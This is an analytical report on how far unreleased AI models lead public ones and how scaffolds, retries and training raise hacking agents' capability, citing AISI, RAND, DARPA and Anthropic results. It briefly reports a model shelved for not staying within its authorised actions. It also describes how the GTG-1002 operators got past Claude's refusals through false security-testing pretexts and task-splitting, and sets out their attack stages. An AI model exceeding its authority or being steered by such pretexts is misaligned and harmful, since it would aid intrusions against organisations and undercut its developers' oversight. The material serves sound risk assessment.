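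Delaying a release widens the gap because staff have the new model while customers still have the old one, whereas pausing training narrows it because staff must also wait for their next model. OpenAI paused the training of its most powerful models again in late September. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that training resumed in October, after OpenAI had strengthened its protections and cut the models off from the internet.

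Biosecurity is a concern as well as hacking. In April 2026, OpenAI restricted access to GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model, because of biosecurity risks, according to R&D World.

Developers also hold models back for commercial secrecy. Delaney and Acharya argue that a company with an AI system that speeds up its research has little reason to sell the same help to competitors. Competitors can also distil a model, meaning train other models on its outputs, but only if they can query it. OpenAI says it is seeing more attempts to distil its models, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

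Developers may also hold models back because of running costs, though this motive is harder to document. A new model may be too expensive to offer to millions of people but worth the money for a few hundred researchers. Costs also fall fast enough to give developers a reason to wait. OpenAI reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, released eleven weeks earlier, and cost less than a third as much to run.

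### The cases of 2026

In this table, "first known use" means the earliest date by which the developer or an outside partner was demonstrably using or testing the model.

| Model | First known use | General release | Interval | Latest known status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March | None, but Claude Fable 5 followed in June | At least 10 weeks, to Fable 5 | Restricted; Mythos 5.2 is the current version |
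| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August | From 3 September, in stages | At least 27 days | Public, with limits on hacking |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | September | None known | Still open | Unreleased as of 6 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | None, but GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November | At least 50 days, to GPT-6.2 Astra | Shelved |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 4 November | None | Still open | Vetted customers only, since 5 November |
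| GPT-6.2 Astra | 10 November | 17 November | At least 7 days | Public, with limits on hacking |

METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March. In April, Anthropic made the model available only to selected organisations, Clarke reported in *Top cybersecurity chief warns of AI dangers*. AISI found it substantially better at offensive hacking than any model it had assessed before, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. On 9 June, Anthropic published the system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5, the public model that followed.

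Fable 5 is a later model and the public never got Mythos Preview, so the ten weeks do not measure how long Anthropic kept Mythos Preview to itself and its partners. A better measure is how long public models took to match its abilities. Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in April and public models had caught up by July, so its lead there lasted about three months at most.

For GPT-6 Astra, 27 days is certainly too short. OpenAI had already run preliminary evaluations by 7 August, so a version good enough to test existed before then. OpenAI also said in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model had helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, which must have happened before the release. But OpenAI kept working on Astra during August, so although its staff may have had the model earlier than customers, they did not necessarily have the version that customers received.

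GPT-6.1 Astra was due for public release in October. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved it because it did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. The cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol went on sale. OpenAI's November announcement compares GPT-6.2 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, so Astra customers went from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2. A model that exceeds its authority is less useful to its developer, so OpenAI staff probably did not get the full benefit of a 50-day lead.

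GPT-6.2 Astra has the shortest interval, a week, because its earliest dated use is AISI's test. thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI had been using both new models internally. On release day, OpenAI said that many employees already used GPT-6.2 Sol as their default for technical and other work. A week is therefore a very poor estimate of how long staff had the new models.

OpenAI developed GPT-6 Cyber from GPT-6 Astra and released it to vetted customers nine weeks after Astra's public release began. OpenAI's researchers had clearly been using GPT-6 Cyber for some time by then. They had used it to find 81 unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, to complete a search for flaws in Linux in which 588 of the exploited flaws were previously unknown, and to secure the infrastructure where OpenAI trains its models. Access can also remain narrow for months within a restricted programme.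 OpenAI introduced the previous specialist model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, to vetted defenders on 10 August and opened it to all Daybreak Red customers on 5 November, 87 days later. Neither Cyber model is available to the public.

OpenAI's mathematics model is the clearest case of an ability that outsiders could see but not use. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Next Web identified it as the model behind OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Earlier, when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Delaney and Acharya pointed out that the company also had a model capable of gold-medal performance at the leading school mathematics olympiad and did not plan to release it for months. Both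 cases show a lead in mathematics, but not that either model was equally far ahead at writing software or running a business.

### A short delay can hide a large jump

Because models arrive in jumps, a developer's staff have the whole advantage of the new model over the old one for as long as their head start lasts. AISI estimated in April that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months. If progress at that rate were smooth, a head start of 27 days would give staff a lead of only about 17% (2^(27/122) ≈ 1.17), which few customers would notice.

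The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra was large. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on three sets of hacking tests. FrontierCyber asks models to find unknown flaws in real systems:

| FrontierCyber challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

On CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack and recover from mistakes, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. OpenAI found a similar jump on ExploitBench, where Astra scored 100%. OpenAI suspected that information about the flaws used in that test had leaked into the training data, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

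If the version OpenAI had by August was close to the final one, the company had a model that was much better at hacking than those its customers had. This lasted only a short time, but an organisation that wanted to break into many systems would not need long.

### Secrecy and the pressure to sell

Delaney and Acharya predicted in 2025 that the gap between internal and public models could widen as AI became useful for AI research, because a company would gain more from keeping such a model than from selling it. They thought some important systems might never be released.

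GPT-6.2 Astra is a good test of that prediction. According to the system card that thezvi quotes, it is OpenAI's first externally released model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement under the company's risk framework. Delaney and Acharya expected developers to keep this kind of model to themselves. OpenAI put it on general sale, 20% cheaper per token than GPT-6 Astra. An internal model could have reached the same level earlier, since the claim covers only external releases. Still, OpenAI evidently did not consider the model's value for research a sufficient reason to keep it from competitors.

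Competition discourages developers from holding models back for long. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI responded with an internal "code red", paused less important projects and released GPT-5.2 just 23 days later, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’*. R&D World cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days in the first months of 2026, down from about 170 days in 2023. At that pace, a company that held back its best model for six months would see each rival release three or four new ones.

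More frequent releases do not necessarily bring the public closer to the internal frontier. If a developer releases a model every G days and uses each one internally for H days before its release, an average of H/G finished models are waiting inside the company. None of the developers publishes H, but with 98 days as an illustration, the public would have been about 0.6 releases behind at the 2023 pace and would be two behind at the 2026 pace. The gap in ability need not be bigger in 2026, because each release may be a smaller step than it used to be.

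OpenAI's work on successive models overlaps. It restarted its large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, six days before it released Astra. A model in training is not yet a usable agent, but this overlap is one reason to expect some internal lead even at a company that releases everything as soon as it can.

The evidence is consistent with unreleased general-purpose models being some weeks to a few months ahead of public ones. Longer leads are more plausible for specialised research models, which would earn less if sold, and for models that fail safety tests. A much longer lead in general ability is possible, because a developer could keep a model entirely secret. But it would forgo revenue from that model while competitors kept releasing theirs, and the known cases from 2026 give little sign that any developer has done this.

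### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building the range with the US security company SpecterOps and, unlike in "The Last Ones", did not plant a route to the target. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design, and Diario TI reports that the NCSC did not find a complete route.

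According to Help Net Security, the network has three separately administered parts, for corporate, management and research systems. Each runs its own Active Directory, Microsoft's software for managing accounts and permissions. The defences include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors each machine for signs of attack. A model starts on an attacker's computer with a connection to the network but no passwords for it. Its objective, the only guidance AISI gave, is to obtain the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the main administrator account for the research systems.

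| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its perfect record does not prove that it always succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 80% would succeed twelve times in a row about 7% of the time.

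AISI was particularly struck that the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this on its earlier ranges. According to Clarke, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in April that models like Mythos were "not finding new attacks" and only exposed more weaknesses. By December, AISI was describing the Astra models' work as original security research.

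The testers misconfigured a router, which made the task easier. The models could disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and so reach protected internal services, including the servers that run Active Directory, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no passwords. AISI compares this to an attacker starting with part of the network already compromised. The results therefore show what the models can do once they are partly inside, but are much weaker evidence of whether they could have got there. AISI plans to correct the mistake and test the outside and inside starting positions separately.

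Other conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, and no person or AI system was responding to attacks. Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, was off because it did not work well with the range's virtual machines. The software lacked any security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. But the lack of old systems could easily have made it harder to attack than a real company, where they are often the weakest point. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

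AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", in a statement quoted by The Jakarta Post. This is reasonable as a description of the models' skill, since a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results. But the results are not a floor for success against real companies, where a security team might notice an intruder at work for 15 or 42 hours. Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies on their own, but he does not see the test as evidence that they could evade a capable security team.

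AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but a model solved it the first time AISI used it. If AISI, which regularly tests models before launch, can misjudge the next generation this badly, people without that access have little chance of guessing what an unreleased model can do.

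### Better models and missing safeguards

Zero Energy tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which are both on general sale, but customers get them with safeguards that AISI had switched off. Those safeguards create the difference between what AISI's agents did and what a customer's agent will do, so a gap can exist even when everyone has the same model.

The two kinds of gap can be separated with three scores on the same test. P is the score of the public version with its safeguards on, Q is the score of the same model without them, and R is the score of the restricted model. The total gap is then

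R − P = (R − Q) + (Q − P).

R − Q is the part of the gap that comes from a better model, and Q − P is the part that comes from safeguards. If Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 share one underlying model, as TecAdmin reported, R − Q is zero and the whole gap comes from safeguards. On Zero Energy, AISI measured Q for both Astra models. P would presumably be close to zero if the safeguards worked as intended, but AISI did not test that.

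OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Cyber on requests for help with exploit chains, bypassing logins and similar work, and it completed 95% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2%, even in the Daybreak Blue version for approved defenders. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* explains that OpenAI had trained the Cyber model to refuse less. Most of the 93-point difference therefore probably comes from fewer refusals rather than greater ability.

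ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a given flaw in a remote target, is a better measure of the difference in ability. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.4% and GPT-5.6 Cyber 32.1%. The special training that turned Astra into GPT-6 Cyber raised the score by about six points, though the gain in ability is smaller if Astra refused some of the tasks. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Cyber also beat Astra on most of the tasks Astra attempted, so the training did more than remove refusals.

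On the same test, Astra scored ten points higher than GPT-5.6 Cyber. From September until GPT-6 Cyber arrived in November, some vetted customers were using a specialist model that was less capable than the public general-purpose one, though it refused fewer requests. Progress between generations had added more capability than specialist training, so a restricted model can fall behind a public one within weeks if its developer does not update it.

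A gap in the model closes when the developer releases the model or a competitor catches up. A gap created by safeguards can last for years if they hold, or disappear in a day if someone finds a way around them. The 27 days given for GPT-6 Astra are the minimum wait for a general-purpose assistant. They don't cover Astra's full hacking ability, which OpenAI has never offered to the general public.

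## What can a well-resourced builder add to a model?

Two groups can rent the same model and build very different agents if one adds better tools, more attempts, further training or a reliable way of checking results. In a 2025 experiment, less than $36 of computing time raised a small open-weight model's score on a hacking test by more than 40%. These additions help most on tasks that the plain model already solves some of the time. Public products soon include many of the same additions. By April 2026, a ready-made agent could solve hacking challenges that technically trained people using the chatbots of August 2025 had found very difficult.

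### Tools, memory, teamwork and training

Specialised tools do work that a language model does slowly or badly. A debugger shows what a program is doing while it runs. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until one causes a crash, which is much faster than having a model generate each input. A private builder can also connect the model to tools that nobody else has, such as a company's internal databases.

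Memory helps because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. An agent that has worked on a network for hours may lose track of what it found at the start unless its scaffold brings back the relevant notes. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, which covers results up to late 2025, lists poor memory among the main reasons agents failed in realistic networks. Agents also struggled to keep to a plan over thousands of steps and to change their approach when they reached a dead end, although they were good at writing individual commands.

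Builders can split a job among several agents, which may run on different models. One agent might look for flaws, another try to prove each flaw is real, and another write the fix. Each agent then has less to keep track of. In the espionage campaign GTG-1002, the attackers built a frontier model into their own software for coordinating this kind of work.

A builder can train the model further on private code, internal records or its own successful runs. GPT-6 Cyber's small lead over GPT-6 Astra on ExploitGym suggests that further training can help even a very strong model, though perhaps not by much.

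### Compute-equivalent gain

These additions are hard to compare, because ten points on a mathematics test may be worth more or less than ten points on a test of general knowledge. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computing power used in training to get the same improvement without the addition.

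A tool's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to increase for a model to perform as well without the tool. Suppose a model scores 40% without the tool and 50% with it. If reaching 50% without the tool would take five times as much training compute, the gain is 5.

Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers trained to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. It then outscored GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much computing power to train, so learning to use tools improved Toolformer's scores on these tests more than a 20-fold increase in training computing power would have. The training in tool use took about 0.1% as much computing power as Toolformer's original training.

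The table gives some of their other estimates.

| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, compared with the plain model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Agent scaffold | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
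| Further training on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | About 10% | The same |

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (2023) found that most of the additions it surveyed improved a model's performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. The extra training usually cost less than 1% of the original training. The paper puts the computing cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million. One percent of that is $500,000, which many more organisations can afford.

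A gain of 20 does not make a model as good overall as one trained with 20 times as much compute, because more training tends to help with almost everything, while a calculator helps only with arithmetic. One method of training models to follow instructions had a gain of more than 3,900 on that task but none on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results instead of running experiments, and those results were not always comparable, so they have little confidence in any single estimate.

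The estimates are also old. In 2023, a builder who made a model reason step by step or gave it a search engine had something most users lacked. Public models now have both features. The figures are still good evidence that cheap additions can matter, but a builder who adds these two to a 2026 model should expect a much smaller gain.

Davidson and colleagues recommended that developers leave a safety buffer by introducing protective measures before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Otherwise, a later addition could raise a model to that level after it had passed its safety tests.

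### What $36 can add

A more direct way to measure what a builder can add is to keep the model fixed and change everything else. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) did this in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. With one attempt at each of 36 tasks from a hacking contest for high-school students, the model solved 58% on average.

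The researchers then tried five kinds of improvement, with a limit of eight hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. They used no stronger model and no outside advice, so the agent could learn only from its own successes and failures.

- They gave the agent more attempts at each task.
- They let it take more steps per attempt.
- After each failure, they had the model rewrite its own instructions for the task.
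- They trained the model on its own successful runs.
- They had the model redesign the agent's workflow.

Within that budget, the score rose from 58% to over 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%. Rewriting the instructions after each failure worked best. It requires only one more request to the model per attempt, and the next attempt can avoid the last one's mistakes.

Training on successful runs improved the model with surprisingly little data. The agent tried 54 practice tasks, separate from the test tasks, and the researchers trained the model on the 33 runs that succeeded. After five passes through this data, the model also did better on the test tasks. After ten passes, it was better at solving practice tasks on the first try, but its answers had become more alike and further tries helped less.

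The size of these gains depends on whether the attacker can start again after a failed attempt. Someone who has copied a program to their own computer can attack it as often as they like without being noticed. A live login page may lock the account after several failures, so the attacker has to improve the agent on practice targets beforehand. This takes more computing time, and Wei and colleagues found that small computing budgets produced less improvement in this setting.

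The baseline also leaves a lot of room for improvement. An agent that solves 95% of a test's tasks cannot gain 40%, and a small model on school-level tasks may benefit from help that a frontier model does not need. If testing stops while the score is still rising, the result depends partly on the tester's budget. Wei and colleagues recommend that safety testers keep increasing the number of attempts and steps until the score stops rising.

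### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If an agent succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of failing 20 times in a row, so it has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. It would need 59 tries to raise that chance to 95%.

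Failures are rarely independent. Suppose an agent can break into one target in ten about half the time and can never break into the other nine, so its average success rate is 5%. Twenty tries will almost certainly get it into the easy target but won't help with the rest. Its chance of breaking into a randomly chosen target in twenty tries is therefore about 10%, compared with 64% if failures were independent.

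Real agents do get stuck like this. Anthropic reports that at a hacking contest for technology companies in June 2025, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and only two more over the next two days. If every hour had been an independent try with the same chance of success, Claude would have solved about 29 challenges within six hours. Wei and colleagues saw their agent keep issuing the same command, so letting it take more steps often achieved nothing.

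People seem to be better than AI agents at giving up on a bad idea. In Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, agents running on three 2025 models were very good at tasks with a clear target but did worse with less direction. SC Media describes a case from the study in which an agent worked for an hour and used its tools about 500 times without finding the weakness. A human analyst searched more widely and, within about five minutes, found an exposed administration page that still had its default password. This is one reason to build an agent from several different models or methods, because they are less likely to all fail on the same task.

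Repeated attempts also help only if somebody can tell which one worked. Suppose the 5% agent produces 20 answers, and an automatic checker approves every correct answer but also 10% of the wrong ones. If the builder uses the first answer that passes, it will be correct about a third of the time. Without a checker, the builder can do no better than pick an answer at random, which has a 5% chance of being correct. Hackers can usually tell at once whether an attempt succeeded, but a biologist may need to run an experiment that costs far more than generating the 20 answers.

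Defenders may also notice a failed attempt and shut the attacker out. If the risk of this is one in five for each failure, most campaigns will end before they succeed.

| Conditions for 20 tries at an average of 5% each | Chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| Independent tries and a perfect checker | 64% |
| The checker approves 10% of wrong answers | 33% |
| Each failure has a 20% chance of ending the attack | 21% |
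| Nine targets in ten are impossible | 10% |

Impossible targets matter much less to an attacker who will accept any victim. With one try at each of 1,000 targets and an average success rate of 5%, the attacker can expect to break into about 50, even if most of the others were impossible from the start. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue for this reason that agents need not be expert hackers to be profitable. At a 5% success rate and $2 a try, each success costs $40 on average. A bigger running budget may therefore be worth more to a criminal who will take any victim than to a spy who needs to get into one particular ministry.

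### Choosing the right model for each task

A builder with access to many models can send each task to the one most likely to solve it. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, estimated how much this could add. They ran 21 models on 16 benchmarks covering programming, reasoning, medicine and other subjects, ten times per question. They then calculated the score of a perfect selector, which always picks the model with the best chance of answering correctly. On average, it would have made 54% fewer errors than the best single model on each benchmark.

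With 21 models and only ten runs each, some model will look better on a question than it really is by luck, and a selector that picks the highest observed score will often pick that model. Fowler and colleagues corrected for this by estimating how far the scores would fall with many more runs, and they reported the lower figures.

Even so, 54% makes the improvement look larger than it was on most difficult tasks. It is an average of percentages, so a tiny gain on an easy test can raise it a lot. On one set of Python problems, the score rose from 97.4% to 99.5%, which is about 80% fewer errors but only two more correct answers per hundred. The average score across all the benchmarks rose from 82.4% to 88.8%, or 36% fewer errors. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line, the score rose from 40.8% to 49.0%, or 14% fewer errors.

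Spending more made a bigger difference on that test. The score reached 74.2% when every model had ten tries and a judge, assumed to be free and never wrong, picked out any correct result. The cost per task rose from $2.61 to about $123. Across all 16 benchmarks, the same method removed 82% of errors.

Both results are upper limits, because nobody has a perfect selector or a perfect judge. The models tested were also from 2025, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If one new model were better than the others at everything, a selector would always choose it and add nothing. Most of the researchers work at Martian, a company that develops software for choosing between models, so they have a commercial interest in a large result. Still, a builder with several models could quite plausibly do noticeably better than a customer with one, especially on varied work. A perfect selector could also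 have matched the best single model at 85% lower cost, so the same technique could make an agent cheaper instead of better.

### Seven teams with the same budget

The largest public test of expert-built agents is the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams had to build systems that could find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined the code, logs and scores of the seven finalists, who had beaten 35 other teams. In the final, the systems ran for about 143 hours and searched for 63 flaws, most of which the organisers had planted.

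Each finalist could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on commercial AI models. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's description of its winning system, competitors could use the internet only to reach models the organisers had approved and resources needed to build their systems. Since the teams had equal budgets and could use the same models, the differences between them came mostly from engineering.

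| Team | Approach | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team Atlanta | Many independent methods, including eight repair agents | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | Fixed workflows with mid-range models | 219.4 |
| Theori | Agents with a lot of freedom to act | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | Simple design with 23 separate strategies | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 53 components and the widest range of techniques | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Mostly conventional fuzzing, with AI models assisting | 105.0 |
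| Lacrosse | Several AI models in a team of agents | 9.6 |

Team Atlanta scored about 40 times as much as Lacrosse. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to reliability rather than better ideas about AI. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on but later gained few points, probably because one very large program needed about a terabyte of disk space. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its points for repairs because of a software bug. It scored 70.1 points for demonstrating flaws, close to Team Atlanta's 79.6, even though it used AI models only in supporting roles.

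The ranking therefore shows how much difference experienced engineers can make to an agent that has to run for six days with nobody there to restart it, not which design gets the most out of a model. Neither a short benchmark nor a comparison of the underlying models would have shown this difference.

The competition also penalised teams that could not tell which of their repairs were correct. Only about 32% of Theori's repairs were correct, and the resulting penalty dropped it from second place to third.

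The finalists had to publish their systems, so other builders can now start from the winners' code. Few companies or governments would agree to publish an agent they had funded themselves.

### What novices get without building anything

A private builder's advantage also depends on how good the ready-made alternative is. The research institute RAND first tested whether the best chatbots of August 2025 helped people with hacking challenges (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026). The participants included novices and technically trained people, some with a background in security, and they had up to eight hours. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and hardly anyone solved the harder challenges.

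*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) repeated the challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's commercially available coding agent, running on Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The researchers gave it simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when a process froze. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

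Between the two studies, newer models replaced older ones, an agent replaced the chatbot, and a person no longer had to understand the advice and carry it out. RAND's results can't show how much each change contributed. In at least one case, a model saved time by building on what a different model had already done to the target. The targets had no active defenders, so the studies do not show that a novice could attack a well-run company.

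A novice no longer needs to build an agent to solve these challenges. Claude Code comes with the tools, memory and ability to retry that an expert would once have had to assemble. An expert's private agent might do better on harder targets, but these challenges could not measure any such advantage because Claude Code solved them all.

### Booz Allen's case for testing the whole system

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that risk increasingly comes from the full system, including the harness and tools, and not the model alone. The company ranked 18 models by testing them with almost no software around them. Each model controlled an attacker's computer by typing one command at a time, with no list of tools or other help.

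A model's overall score is the average of two others. One measures how well it finds flaws in compiled programs without seeing their source code, and the other measures how far it gets in an attack on a simulated company network:

| Model | Finding flaws | Attacking the network | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | 80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | 13 |

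Booz Allen says an attack harness let Sonnet rival Mythos, but it does not report the combination's score, the number of runs or the cost. It also does not say whether Sonnet caught up on both parts of the test. If the harness had raised Sonnet's network score to 86 but left its score for finding flaws at zero, its overall score would have been 43, enough for fourth place but far behind Mythos.

Other results in the same study suggest that the model still matters a lot for finding flaws. Nearly all the leading models found a flaw that the testers had planted in a small program. Only Anthropic's frontier models identified a real flaw in a large software library, and only Mythos 5 understood it well enough to exploit it. Another leading model examined the right part of the code but concluded that it was safe, so more tools or attempts might not have helped.

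Some of Sonnet's improvement could also have come from fewer refusals. Booz Allen notes that a model may refuse an attack in one setting but carry it out when it has specialised tools or the task is worded differently. In that case, the harness would have got around a safeguard without making the model more capable.

Booz Allen sells technology to US defence and security agencies. In its report, the company urges the government to speed up work on AI for both attack and defence and to test complete AI systems. It also advertises countermeasures that cut attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests. A finding that cheap software can turn an ordinary model into a dangerous one is good for that business. The finding may still be true, but the company's commercial interest is a reason to want the missing numbers.

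The general argument is sound even if the Sonnet result turns out to be exaggerated. Researchers can compare models by testing them without tools, but this doesn't show what someone could do with one. A test of a complete system does show what that system can do, though someone else may build a better one the following month.

### Do stronger models make scaffolds unnecessary?

An elaborate scaffold may only make up for a model's weaknesses. If so, a stronger model will make it pointless. A model that can plan a long attack does not need a builder to break the attack into steps, and might do worse if forced to follow the builder's plan.

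The evidence from 2026 supports part of this. A novice using Claude Code and plain prompts could solve every challenge in RAND's test. When Mythos started with a stolen password, it took over Booz Allen's network in every attempt without a scaffold. GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest range with no guidance beyond its objective. In the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, Fuzzing Brain's simple design beat Shellphish's 53-component system, although Shellphish also suffered from configuration errors.

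But scaffolds have clearly continued to help some models. If Booz Allen's claim about Sonnet is roughly right, a harness in 2026 added more than several months of model progress, at least for attacks on networks. AISI's earlier results in software engineering suggest the same. OpenAI had some of the strongest models available and still used an automated pipeline to search Linux for flaws.

Sometimes nobody can separate the effect of a better model from the effect of better scaffolding. On Irregular's hardest private tasks, frontier models solved almost nothing until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Irregular credits better reasoning, training data and scaffolding together. Because it changed the scaffolds along with the models, its results do not show what either change would have achieved alone.

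The most likely explanation is that stronger models replace some additions but not others. Advice about what to do next loses its value once the model can choose the next step better than the person who wrote the advice. A fuzzer still tries inputs faster than any model can, and a model still needs access to a private database to use what is in it. A larger budget still pays for more attempts, and the builder needs a checker to find the successful ones. Zhuo and colleagues want researchers to move from agents with hand-written workflows to agents trained for security work. That would reduce the need for scaffolding, but a builder would still need expertise and good practice environments to train the agent.

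A private builder has the greatest advantage on tasks that a model completes only some of the time. When a public agent already succeeds every time, the builder can make the work faster or cheaper but can't raise the success rate, and when a model has no chance of succeeding, more attempts are wasted. As models get stronger, the tasks they complete only some of the time become harder. Those tasks often take longer and cost more per attempt, so money could become more important even as clever scaffolding becomes less important.

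## What is known about the agents that states build?

State-linked hackers have mostly built their agents from a rented or downloadable model, public agent software and ordinary hacking tools, all of which anyone can get. In the best-documented case, a group that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations in 2025 and broke into a handful of them. The best state systems could be much stronger, because outsiders usually learn of an agent when its users were careless, acted conspicuously or rented a model from a company that was monitoring its use. If states are ahead, their lead is probably larger in complete operations against targets they have studied than in the models themselves.

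### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

The group rented the same Claude as other customers. It ran copies of Claude Code inside a framework it had written. The framework split each attack into small tasks, gave them to different copies of Claude and kept track of the results over several days. It connected Claude to hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol, a public standard for linking models to other software.

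Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with cyberattacks, but the operators got around this by claiming to work for legitimate security companies and telling Claude that it was helping to test defences. Splitting up the attack also helped them, because a task such as checking whether a password works looks harmless to a model that cannot see the rest.

A typical attack went like this:

1. An operator entered a target. Claude scanned its systems, listed the services running on them and looked for weaknesses.
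2. Claude wrote an exploit and checked that it would work.
3. The operator read Claude's findings and approved the break-in.
4. Claude collected passwords and certificates inside the network and tested which systems they opened. Operators authorised access to the most sensitive ones.
5. Claude searched databases and sorted what it found by intelligence value. An operator approved what to steal.
6. Claude documented the attack, so that someone else could continue it. The group apparently handed some of its access to other teams.

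Anthropic gives two examples of how long the model and the people worked:

| Stage | Claude | Human operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Searching a database and copying data | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |

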